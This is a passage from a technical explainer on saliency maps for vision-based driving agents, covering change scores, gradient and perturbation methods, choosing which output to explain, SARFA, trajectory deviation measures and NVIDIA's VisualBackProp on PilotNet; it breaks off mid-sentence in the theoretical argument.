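# Saliency maps for vision-based driving agents: finding the image regions that influenced an action

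## What a saliency map of a driving agent is meant to show

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image that scores each region by its influence on a neural network's output. A driving agent is a trained network that turns camera images into steering, braking or a planned path, and engineers use saliency maps to find out which parts of an image led it to act as it did. Bright colour over a cyclist, for example, suggests that the cyclist affected the manoeuvre. Several families of methods produce heatmaps that look similar but represent quite different quantities.

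Demand for these maps came from a change in how engineers build self-driving systems. The older modular design uses separate programs to detect objects, predict their motion, plan a path and control the car. When a modular car misbehaves, an engineer can inspect what each program passed to the next and discover, for example, that the detector missed a van. End-to-end driving replaces that chain with one learned network. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) define it broadly as any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. They also note that with few intermediate outputs to inspect, it is difficult or even impossible to work out why the model misbehaved.

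The term causes confusion because vision researchers also use "saliency map" for a picture of where people look, usually recorded with an eye tracker. Driving research has large collections of these recordings. Comparing such a gaze map with an agent's saliency map may show whether the agent relies on roughly the same evidence as a human driver, but a close match doesn't prove what influenced the network. From here on, "saliency map" means the agent's.

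### From camera image to action

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes new numbers from the numbers before it, and a unit's output for a given input is its activation. In a convolutional network, a filter, a small block of learned weights, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and typically sets negative results to zero. The resulting grid of activations is a feature map. One filter may respond to vertical edges, and a filter several layers later to something like a wheel. A feature map keeps the layout of the image, so an analyst can enlarge it and overlay it on the image. Deeper maps are usually coarser, and each of their activations depends on a wider patch of the scene.

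Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, handle an image as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers that represents one piece of the image. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model of the same name, whose encoder cuts an image of 448 by 280 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide. The encoder then halves the grid in each direction, which leaves 16 columns and 10 rows, or 160 tokens. Each token corresponds to a square of 28 by 28 pixels, which could contain an entire distant pedestrian. A heatmap built from those tokens has only 160 cells, so any smooth outline that appears around a person comes from interpolation.

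Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, converts the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. An attention weight therefore sets how much one position draws on another at one step of the computation. There are many such steps, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) counts 36 transformer blocks in Alpamayo 1's language decoder alone.

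Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text, may write out its reasoning, and outputs actions. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the model turns inputs into actions. The language part processes the camera images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, then writes a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A separate action module has its own tokens, which at every layer attend to one another and to the stored keys and values of the images and text. Starting from random noise, the module refines a series of acceleration and curvature values, which the system converts into a path. A pedestrian in the image can thus affect the path directly, through the image tokens, or indirectly, through what the model wrote about the pedestrian.

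Driving agents deliver their decisions in three common forms:

- **Scores for discrete actions**, such as one number each for braking, turning left and turning right. The agent takes the action with the highest score.
- **A continuous control value**, most often the steering angle. Tampuu and colleagues found that the majority of end-to-end models up to 2020 put out steering and speed for the next moment, and that some designers sorted the steering angle into bins, which turns it back into a choice among discrete options.
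- **A trajectory**, the series of positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write it either as a list of waypoints or as continuous profiles of speed and curvature.

A saliency map explains a single number, called the target output. This number can be the braking score or the steering angle. A trajectory must first be reduced to one number, such as the car's planned speed two seconds ahead.

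### The change score

Let $f(x)$ be the target output for the image $x$, and let $x_{-r}$ be the same image after someone has altered region $r$ by blurring it, masking it or painting plausible background over it. The change score of the region is

$$\Delta_r = f(x) - f(x_{-r}).$$

Suppose the braking score is 0.90 on the original image. If an editor removes a pedestrian, the score falls to 0.20, so the pedestrian's change score is 0.70. Removing only a parked van lowers the braking score to 0.89, for a change score of 0.01. Removing only a green traffic light raises it to 0.97, so the light's change score is −0.07, which means the light was lowering the braking score. Each change score depends on what the editor puts in the removed region's place.

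When the model outputs a trajectory, researchers often measure the distance between two paths instead. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erase an object from the camera frames, run the model again and compute how far the new path lies from the old one. They report that distance relative to the shift caused by blanking the cameras entirely, because a shift of 20 centimetres means little without knowing how far the path moves when the model has no visual input. However, a distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the object slowed the car or sped it up.

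The change score also gives a way to sort the methods. The cheapest ones never measure a change at all. They take the size of the activations at each location, or the attention weights, and paint those over the image. Such a map shows where the network responded strongly, which is a different matter from what it used. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, came across a clear case while studying a model that scores candidate trajectories. In one scene an internal feature tied to yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, yet the model chose to go straight, and the feature counted against the chosen path. A map of activation size would have lit up the markings as if they supported the decision. (The negative contribution is itself a calculation, traced backward through the network from the path's score; the researchers did not get it by erasing the markings.)

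Gradient methods estimate the change. A gradient gives the rate at which the target output responds to a tiny nudge in each pixel or activation, and multiplying that rate by the size of an edit gives an approximate change score:

$$\Delta_r \approx \sum_{i \in r} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

where $x'_i$ is the value that pixel $i$ would take after the edit. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every pixel at once. The approximation holds for small edits and can fail badly for large ones. Take a braking score that an S-shaped (logistic) function squeezes between 0 and 1. If the internal evidence for braking stands at 6 with a pedestrian in view and at −2 without, the score drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a true change of 0.88. At 6 the curve is almost flat, and the gradient estimate comes to 0.02. The pedestrian would barely show on the map.

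The remaining methods make the edit, run the network again and record the difference. This measures the change score directly but requires one run per region, plus one for the original image. Covering the 160 cells of a single Alpamayo-R1 image one at a time therefore takes 161 runs. Motzkus and Bernhard combine estimation and measurement to rank internal features. Testing every feature exactly would take too much computation, so they use gradients to draw up a shortlist, then reset each shortlisted feature to its average value and record how much the model's scores change.

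"Activation-change saliency" describes scoring an image region by how much the network's activations or outputs change, or are estimated to change, when the region changes. It is not the name of any one of these algorithms.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper from research on language models, calls an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people and "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A saliency map can have either property without the other.

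A saliency map can look plausible without being faithful to what the agent's action depended on. For example, when a car brakes before a crossing, the map might highlight a pedestrian at the kerb. An engineer then erases the pedestrian, fills in the pavement behind, and runs the agent again on the edited image. If the braking command is the same, the braking did not depend on the pedestrian, and the agent may have been responding to the brake lights of the car ahead.

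This test can miss regions that influenced the action. If the pedestrian and the brake lights were each enough to trigger braking, removing either one alone would not change the command, so both would get a change score of zero. Only removing them together would reveal the dependence. If the command doesn't change when the pedestrian is removed, the agent did not need the pedestrian, given everything else in the frame, but the pedestrian may still have had an effect inside the network.

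A faithful map can also look wrong. Tampuu and colleagues mention a car hidden in the dark whose headlights reflect off other objects, a cue that an end-to-end network could learn. If the network relied on that cue, a faithful map might highlight a patch of wall, and a reviewer who expected to see a vehicle highlighted would probably call the map a mistake.

Recent work on written explanations suggests that the gap is a practical problem in current driving models. Manalu and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models that state reasons for their manoeuvres. Changing the meaning of the stated reason moved the trajectory much less than blanking the cameras did. They tested sentences, so their results don't show how often heatmaps mislead, but the risk is of the same kind. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *What Do They See?* that a convincing rationale need not rest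 on the right visual evidence.

### What developers, investigators and passengers need

Developers want saliency maps to help them fix a driving agent's faults. NVIDIA writes in its guide to the Alpamayo 2 Super model that written reasoning helps diagnose whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in generating the action. Motzkus and Bernhard describe debugging without such a tool as repeated rounds of data collection and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. To help with repairs, a saliency map would have to identify a cause that recurs across many scenes and whose correction changes the driving. A single heatmap is weak evidence of such a cause. If it is dark over a cyclist the car nearly hit, the network may have failed to detect the cyclist, or it may have detected the cyclist but given that no weight, and those faults need different repairs.

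Accident investigators and regulators ask a narrower question and apply a stricter standard. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) link the need for explanations to accountability and regulatory compliance. An investigator would need the map to establish that the same version of the software would have acted differently at the recorded moment if the object had not been there. This requires the saved camera frames, the other inputs, the exact network weights, and an edit removing the object that an opposing expert cannot dismiss as unrealistic. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

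Passengers mostly want reassurance. The user experiment in *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) found that whether they need an explanation depends on the driving situation and the passenger. To justify a passenger's trust, a map would have to show that the car reliably responds to the hazards that matter. But a passenger can't check this and may well be content with any map that highlights the right object. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, and this concern clearly applies to a dashboard display designed to calm people.

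### The agents behind the methods

Leading driving models are now mostly transformers that output trajectories. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes one built entirely from transformer parts. It compresses the tokens from each camera into a small set of summary tokens, generates candidate trajectories from them and scores each candidate. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion parameters and returns 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds. In its published examples, the input is four frames from each of six cameras, so a complete saliency map would have to cover 24 images. Current models vary widely in size. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only agent with 68 million parameters that scores ahead of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator.

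Much of the saliency literature studied simpler agents than today's driving models. Some were small convolutional networks such as NVIDIA's PilotNet, which produced a steering command from a front camera. Others played Atari video games, and researchers blurred the screen patch by patch to see whether the chosen move changed. As late as 2020, Tampuu and colleagues knew of no notable use of gradient-based maps in end-to-end driving. Results on driving networks from those years are now of historical interest, but the methods carry over to newer models with varying success. The first difficulty is that a trajectory of 64 waypoints has no obvious single output to compute the map for.

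## Choosing which output to explain

Like an agent that outputs trajectories, an agent with only three possible actions produces several numbers that could be explained, and each can give a different map of the same frame. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives an early demonstration using Enduro, an Atari racing game. Its network had two internal outputs. One rated how good the current situation was, and the other rated how much better each action was than the alternatives. The gradient map for the first output highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The map for the second stayed mostly dark on an empty road and lit up when a car was immediately ahead.

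### Raw scores and probabilities

A network that picks among discrete actions usually computes a raw score (a logit) for each one. The softmax function then turns the raw scores $z_a$ into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The probability of each action depends only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose braking, continuing and turning left have raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, and blurring the sky changes them to 2, 0 and −2. A raw-score map would show the sky as a strong reason to brake, because the score for braking dropped by 3. But the probability of braking is 0.87 both before and after the blur, so the sky had no effect on the choice.

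*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the image to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can give the raw-score gradients any structure. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by modifying an image classifier without changing its probabilities. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, then no longer located a soccer ball correctly from the raw scores, although its maps from the probabilities stayed the same. Because the modification was deliberate, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the same fault.

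Probabilities have a weakness of their own, which the gradient makes visible:

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x_i} = p_a\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i} - \sum_b p_b\,\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum inside the bracket is the average effect of pixel $i$ on all the raw scores. Subtracting it removes any shift that the actions share, which is why the sky disappears from the map. But when the agent is almost certain of action $a$, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the map fades, as it did for the pedestrian on the flat part of the logistic curve.

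In image classification, the *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found that tracing gradients back from the probabilities gave a more relevant explanation of why the network predicted one class rather than the others. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the better output to explain depended on the method. Grad-CAM-type methods did better on probabilities, methods that add up gradients along a path between two images did better on raw scores, and plain gradients did better sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. Two heatmaps can therefore differ only because one explains a raw score and the other a probability.

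### Why brake and not continue?

A contrastive target avoids both problems. It is the difference between the raw scores of two actions:

$$z_{\text{brake}} - z_{\text{continue}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{brake}}}{p_{\text{continue}}}$$

A saliency map can explain the difference between the logits for braking and another action. A shift common to both logits cancels out, and the difference can keep growing after the probability of braking has levelled off near 1. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this kind of comparison as moving from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?", and its method uses gradients to answer the second question, without editing the image.

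The regions a saliency map highlights depend on which alternative the agent's action is compared with. If a car stops behind a bus, a map explaining why it braked rather than continued should highlight the bus, while one explaining why it didn't overtake may highlight a lorry in the oncoming lane. The agent's second choice is a reasonable default for debugging, but an accident investigator would probably pick the action that would have avoided the crash. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead train a model that produces a separate mask for every candidate action, including those the agent rejected.

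### Expected reward

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for a reward, often output a Q-value for each action. This is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its usual policy. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) computed maps from the Q-values of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. The trouble with this target is that a Q-value is the sum of two parts:

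$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, or state. The state value $V$ measures how good that situation is, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. An image region can change $Q$ by changing either $V$ or $A$.

Consider an agent with Q-values of 10 for braking, 4 for continuing and 7 for swerving. Erasing a pedestrian raises the value of continuing to 13 and leaves the other two alone. Hiding the open road beyond the junction lowers all three by 3. The change scores then depend heavily on the target:

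| Target output | Pedestrian | Open road |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of braking | 0 | 3 |
| State value (the highest Q-value) | −3 | 3 |
| Braking minus the average of all actions | 3 | 0 |
| Braking minus continuing | 9 | 0 |

When an agent brakes for a pedestrian, a saliency map of the Q-value can highlight the open road and leave out the pedestrian. The open road raises the Q-value of every action by a similar amount, so it doesn't explain why the agent chose to brake.

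The third row relies on a convention for splitting $Q$ into $V$ and $A$. Wang and colleagues point out that $Q$ alone does not determine the split, because adding a constant to $V$ and subtracting it from $A$ gives the same Q-value. They fixed the split by subtracting the average of $A$ across actions. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) used the same subtraction and found that the best method for explaining the choice of action was not the best for explaining the state value.

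An actor-critic agent has separate outputs for the choice of action (the actor) and the state value (the critic), so explaining why a car braked requires a saliency map of the actor. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) mapped both outputs in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* and found that the maps generally highlighted very different regions. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the trained actor's map centred on the ball and paddle. The critic's map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent could tunnel through the wall for a run of points.

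Q-values also combine rewards expected at different times. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by time step and makes separate maps for the reward one step ahead and forty steps ahead. It also compares firing with doing nothing in the submarine game Seaquest. Firing brings a reward sooner, doing nothing brings it later, and after that the expected rewards converge. These differences would largely cancel if they were added up into Q-values. The Q-value of braking would likewise combine the time lost now with a collision avoided seconds later.

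### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) presents a score designed to isolate a region's effect on one chosen action. Its leading example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen changes the expected reward of every move, so a map based on Q-values highlights that queen, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a measure that compares all the action probabilities highlights the pawn, which is also irrelevant to the trap.

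Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines a test for each kind of error. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original input and $s'$ the input with one region altered. Specificity is the drop in the chosen action's share after a softmax over the Q-values:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

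A region that moves all the Q-values equally gets $\Delta p = 0$. For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies the softmax to the rest:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,a')}} \quad \text{for } a \neq \hat a$$

It then measures how far the alteration reshuffled those other actions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

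$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

$K$ equals 1 if the other actions keep their proportions and falls towards 0 as they shift. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose a driving agent assigns probabilities of 0.7 to braking, 0.2 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right. These are used here in place of the softmax values. Altering region A changes them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and altering region B changes them to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Each alteration lowers the probability of braking by 0.3, so $\Delta p = 0.3$ for both regions.

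With A altered, left and right keep their two-to-one ratio. Hence $D_{KL} = 0$, $K = 1$ and $S = 0.6/1.3 \approx 0.46$. With B altered, the shares of left and right go from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/6 and 5/6. That gives $D_{KL} \approx 0.53$, $K \approx 0.65$ and $S \approx 0.41$. (Huber and colleagues print the two distributions in the opposite order, which makes B's score 0.40 and leaves the ranking as it is.)

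Other targets rank the same two regions differently:

| Target or measure | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half the squared difference of all probabilities | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence between all probabilities | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Brake rather than left (log ratio) | 1.25 | −0.13 |
| Brake rather than right (log ratio) | 1.25 | 2.17 |
| SARFA | 0.46 | 0.41 |

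The second row applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to probabilities. They applied it to raw scores because the maps were sharper, so their version also reacts to shifts in the scores that leave every probability unchanged. The third row is the measure that *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) used on an agent driving along a motorway in the CARLA simulator.

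SARFA ranks A first, but that ranking is debatable. Altering B makes the agent turn right, since 0.5 now beats 0.4, whereas altering A only brings turning left level with braking. If B contains a cyclist on the right who rules out the right turn, the cyclist is a good reason for braking, yet SARFA gives the cyclist a lower score for affecting the alternatives. This penalty suits the chess pawn, which has nothing to do with the trap, but in traffic a hazard often matters because it makes one alternative worse.

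SARFA's harmonic mean makes sense only when $\Delta p$ is positive, so regions that counted against the action need a separate treatment. Its softmax also depends on the scale of the rewards. Q-values of 10.0, 9.8 and 9.7 give the best action a share of 0.39. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise that share to 0.84 without changing the agent's preferences. Rescaling the rewards can therefore change the ranking of regions.

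Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved 57% of puzzles with no map and 72% with SARFA maps. With maps from two earlier methods, they did worse than with no map, solving 41% and 25%. The study measured how well the maps helped people find the right move, which is not a test of faithfulness. Zuo and colleagues show two scenes from Super Mario in which SARFA missed the enemies that they judged, from looking at the scenes, to be the reason for the move.

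### Steering angles and speeds

A steering angle can be positive or negative, and an ordinary map can easily lose the sign. For example, an agent might be driving straight ahead between a van parked on the right and an oncoming car on the left. Without the van, it would steer 4 degrees to the right. If right is positive, the van's change score is 0 − 4 = −4, a push to the left. Without the oncoming car, the agent would steer 3 degrees to the left, so that car's score is +3. A map of absolute values highlights both vehicles but doesn't show that they push in opposite directions, and a map of only positive values leaves out the van. An analyst needs separate maps for pushes to the left and right, or a single map in two colours.

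According to *What is Saliency?*, a documentation page for the older Python library keras-vis, the default map for a self-driving car shows only the parts of the image that increase the steering angle. Users have to reverse the sign of the gradients to see the parts that decrease it. A positive gradient means only that brightening a pixel would steer the car further right. Estimating an object's effect on the steering also requires multiplying the gradients by the difference between the actual pixels and their replacements.

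The library has a third setting for regions that "maintain" the current angle, which makes the pixels with the smallest gradients the brightest. This is hard to defend, because a patch of wall that doesn't affect the steering also has a tiny gradient. *Visualizing attention on self driving car*, a worked example for the library, applies the setting to a toy car steering hard left at −0.93. The map highlighted an object in the right-hand corner, and its author suspected that objects on that side were causing the turn. Erasing the lane marking changed the output to −0.999, which showed that the car didn't need the marking to steer hard left. The test didn't measure the objects' influence, because they were still in the image.

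*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that the user should state a reference value when explaining a continuous output. Suppose an agent plans to drive at 30 km/h. The car ahead limits it to 30, a bend limits it to 40, and the road's speed limit is 50. The car alone explains why the agent chose 30 rather than 40, but the bend also helps explain why it chose 30 rather than 50. For the comparison with 50, Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, assign −15 km/h to the car and −5 km/h to the bend. The scores add up to the −20 km/h difference and keep its unit, so an engineer can read them as speeds. Many methods implicitly use zero as the reference, but people seldom want to know why the agent plans to drive at 30 km/h rather than stand still.

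### Trajectories

Some models rate a set of candidate paths, and a saliency map can explain any of these ratings. It can also explain the difference between the top two ratings, which is a contrastive target. Motzkus and Bernhard studied two such models, GTRS and iPad. Both predict a driving-quality score made up of components such as progress, collision avoidance and obedience to traffic lights. iPad concentrates on the overall score, while GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each component.

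When a model has separate heads, each concern can have its own map, which matters because one object can raise one component and lower another, and an overall score blends the two effects. In GTRS, internal features that respond to a car ahead also influenced the traffic-light head, a link the overall score would have hidden. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this link to a correlation in the training data, where a car close in front often coincides with a junction or a red light.

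The choice of path also matters. The same features had a much stronger influence on the collision heads for paths likely to hit the car ahead than for the winning path, which already avoids it. Explaining a rejected path that would have hit a pedestrian may therefore reveal more about whether the pedestrian influenced the model's output. The traffic-light head needs particular care because it gives its maximum score when the scene contains no traffic light. A high score means that the model detected no evidence of a violation, so a map of that score may have nothing to highlight. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend studying the lowest-scoring cases and suggest that future models score violations directly.

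Models such as Alpamayo 1 generate their paths from random noise, so two runs on the same image can differ. Panda and colleagues deal with this by sampling $K$ paths for the original image and $K$ for the edited one, averaging each set, and comparing the averages $\bar p^{\text{orig}}$ and $\bar p^{\text{var}}$ over $T$ waypoints:

$$AD = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\bar p_t^{\text{var}} - \bar p_t^{\text{orig}}\right\|, \qquad FD = \left\|\bar p_T^{\text{var}} - \bar p_T^{\text{orig}}\right\|$$

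AD is the average deviation along the path, and FD is the deviation at its end. If erasing a pothole removes a brief swerve, AD rises while FD may stay near zero. Comparing one sample from each set would mix the effect of the edit with random variation between samples. Picking the closest of the $K$ paths, as accuracy tests for trajectory models often do, would be worse, because one path that happens to match could hide a real change in the others.

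Comparing only the mean paths can miss a large change in the individual paths. Suppose every original path goes straight, and after the edit half pass two metres to the left and half two metres to the right. The mean path still goes straight, so both deviations are zero. Plotting the individual samples would show the split.

Deviation is also unsuitable for a gradient map because it is at its minimum, zero, on the unedited image and has no useful gradient there. A gradient method needs a signed quantity, such as the sideways position of the last waypoint.

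Vision-language-action models also produce text, which is another possible target. An analyst could map the image regions that influenced the probability of the word "stop" in the model's written reasoning, but that map would explain the text and might not explain the path. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from the input of three such models and inspected the new outputs by hand. The new reasoning no longer treated the missing object as present, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the reasoning.

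## Multiplying activations from layer to layer

A map built only from activations needs no target output. The simplest kind shows a network's feature maps unchanged. Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy (2020), in *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, displayed the feature maps of three small networks that steered a simulated car. The network trained on a race track responded mainly to the road's edges, the one trained on a mountain road to solid lane markings, and the one trained to avoid traffic cones to the cones. The researchers took this as confirmation that the networks had learned to detect important features of the scene. They did not test whether those features affected the steering, and a strong response can count against the chosen action, as the response to yellow road markings did in Motzkus and Bernhard's study.

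Raw feature maps also involve a trade-off between detail and relevance. Early layers have fine grids but respond to all kinds of edges, including those of clouds and buildings, while late layers are closer to the output but too coarse to outline anything. In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) combined the layers by multiplying their activations. They developed the method at NVIDIA to debug networks that steer cars.

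### PilotNet

The best-documented test of the method on a real car is in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017). The car's network, PilotNet, learned from front-camera images, each paired with the steering command a human driver gave at that moment. The training set also included images altered to simulate a car off-centre or at an angle, each paired with a command that would bring it back to the middle of the lane. PilotNet outputs $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius, so the output is zero on a straight road, where the radius is infinite.

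After a fixed step that normalises the image, PilotNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. The image is 200 pixels wide and 66 high. The first three convolutional layers use 5-by-5 filters that move two positions at a time, which roughly halves the grid's width and height at each layer, and the last two use 3-by-3 filters that move one position at a time. By the end, each feature map is a single row of 18 cells, and each cell depends on a square of 61 by 61 pixels, almost the full height of the image. The last feature maps therefore show roughly where an object is horizontally, but not vertically.

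The fully connected layers, with 100, 50 and 10 units, turn these features into the steering output. NVIDIA's engineers intended these layers to act as the controller, but trained all the network's layers together, so feature extraction and control are not sharply divided between layers.

### Building the map

VisualBackProp starts from the activations that the network has already computed for the image:

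1. Average the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the last layer's grid to the size of the grid below it.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next grid down, and continue until the map is the size of the image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

If $\bar A_l$ is the averaged grid of layer $l$ and $U$ is the enlargement, the calculation for PilotNet's five convolutional layers is

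$$M_5 = \bar A_5, \qquad M_{l-1} = U(M_l) \odot \bar A_{l-1},$$

where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The enlargement runs the layer's filter in reverse with every weight set to 1. It copies each value to all the positions that the filter covered and adds up the copies where they overlap.

Take a top grid of two by two cells and a lower grid of four by four, with a filter that covers two by two cells and never overlaps itself. Enlarging the top grid turns each cell into a block of four:

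$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&2&2\\0&0&2&2\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the lower grid gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&2&2\\0&0&2&2\end{bmatrix} \odot \begin{bmatrix}0&1&2&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&0&3&0\\2&1&0&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&6&0\\0&0&0&2\end{bmatrix}$$

The peak is 6, the product of a 3 in the lower grid and a 2 from the top grid. The two 2s in the lower grid become 0 because the top grid is 0 there. Rescaling divides every cell by 6, so the peak becomes 1 and the other non-zero cells become 0.33, 0.17 and 0.17.

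The coarse grid removes whole areas, and the finer grid supplies the outlines of what remains. Repeated multiplication also exaggerates contrast. If one region has twice the average activation of another in all five layers, it ends up 32 times as bright. This makes the map crisper, so a crisp map doesn't mean that the network relied on just a few objects.

On PilotNet's images, the maps highlighted lane markings and the bases of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. Where the road had no markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at its edge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, a type that had never appeared in the training data as far as the researchers knew.

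### The displacement test

These maps look plausible, and Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. They divided each image into the pixels where the map exceeded a threshold, with a 30-pixel margin around them, and the remaining background. They then shifted one part sideways, left the other in place, and ran PilotNet on the result. For comparison, they also shifted the whole image.

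Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the median output almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change was proportional to the size of the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together contained most of the information PilotNet used to steer.

The test doesn't show that each highlighted object mattered. If the map highlights a lane marking and a row of bushes, but PilotNet steers by the marking alone, shifting both has the same effect as shifting only the marking. The bushes would then pass the test without influencing the steering. Detecting this would require shifting the bushes separately. The researchers nonetheless cite bushes along the road as an example of a subtle feature that PilotNet learned to recognise.

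The 30-pixel margin makes the test easier to pass. Bojarski and colleagues chose its size by experiment, to allow for the wide patch of the image that each cell in the higher layers responds to. If the margin applies to PilotNet's input, as their description implies, an upright line two pixels wide becomes a strip 62 pixels wide, nearly a third of the image. With margins that large, a much cruder map that marked strong edges near the road might have passed too. Bojarski and colleagues report no comparison with other maps or with random regions of the same size. The median can also hide a sizeable minority of images in which the map was wrong.

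Shifting parts of the image works well for lane keeping, since the right steering angle depends on where things are. It would work poorly for an agent that stops at a red light, because moving the light a few pixels sideways might not change the action, even if the light was the only reason the agent stopped.

### The layers the map leaves out

VisualBackProp uses neither the fully connected layers nor the steering output. Imagine reversing the sign of every weight and bias in PilotNet's last layer. The car would now steer left wherever it used to steer right, yet the map for any given image would be identical. If those weights and biases were all zero, the car would drive straight ahead whatever the camera saw, and the maps would still highlight the lane markings. (Weight-randomisation tests look for this kind of insensitivity by scrambling a network's weights.)

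The map can't distinguish evidence for steering left from evidence for steering right. It may show a parked van and an oncoming car in the same colour even when they influence the steering in opposite directions. It may also highlight an object that has no effect on the output of the fully connected layers.

Because NVIDIA trained the whole network to steer, the convolutional layers were unlikely to develop features that never helped with steering. The map is therefore a reasonable guide to what the network has learned to detect in general, but it is much weaker evidence about a particular decision.

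The difference matters in debugging, as two cases in *VisualBackProp* show. In one image with shadows across the road, the map highlighted the lane markings only between the shadows. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that the network needed more training images with shadows, but its steering wheel angle was off by only 0.83 degrees. In another image, the angle was off by 68.64 degrees, and the map highlighted objects beside the road instead of the lane marking. They attributed this to a shortage of sharp turns in the training data. They may be right, but the map doesn't establish that the roadside objects caused the error. Because the last step rescales every map to a maximum of 1, some region will look bright even when all the activations are weak.

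### The theoretical argument

The case for multiplying activations rests on an analogy with flow through a network of pipes. Pixels are the sources, and the units in the last convolutional layer are the outlets. Each connection multiplies the flow by its weight. If units had no biases and passed on negative values unchanged, the contribution of a pixel $X$ with value $\gamma(X)$ would be

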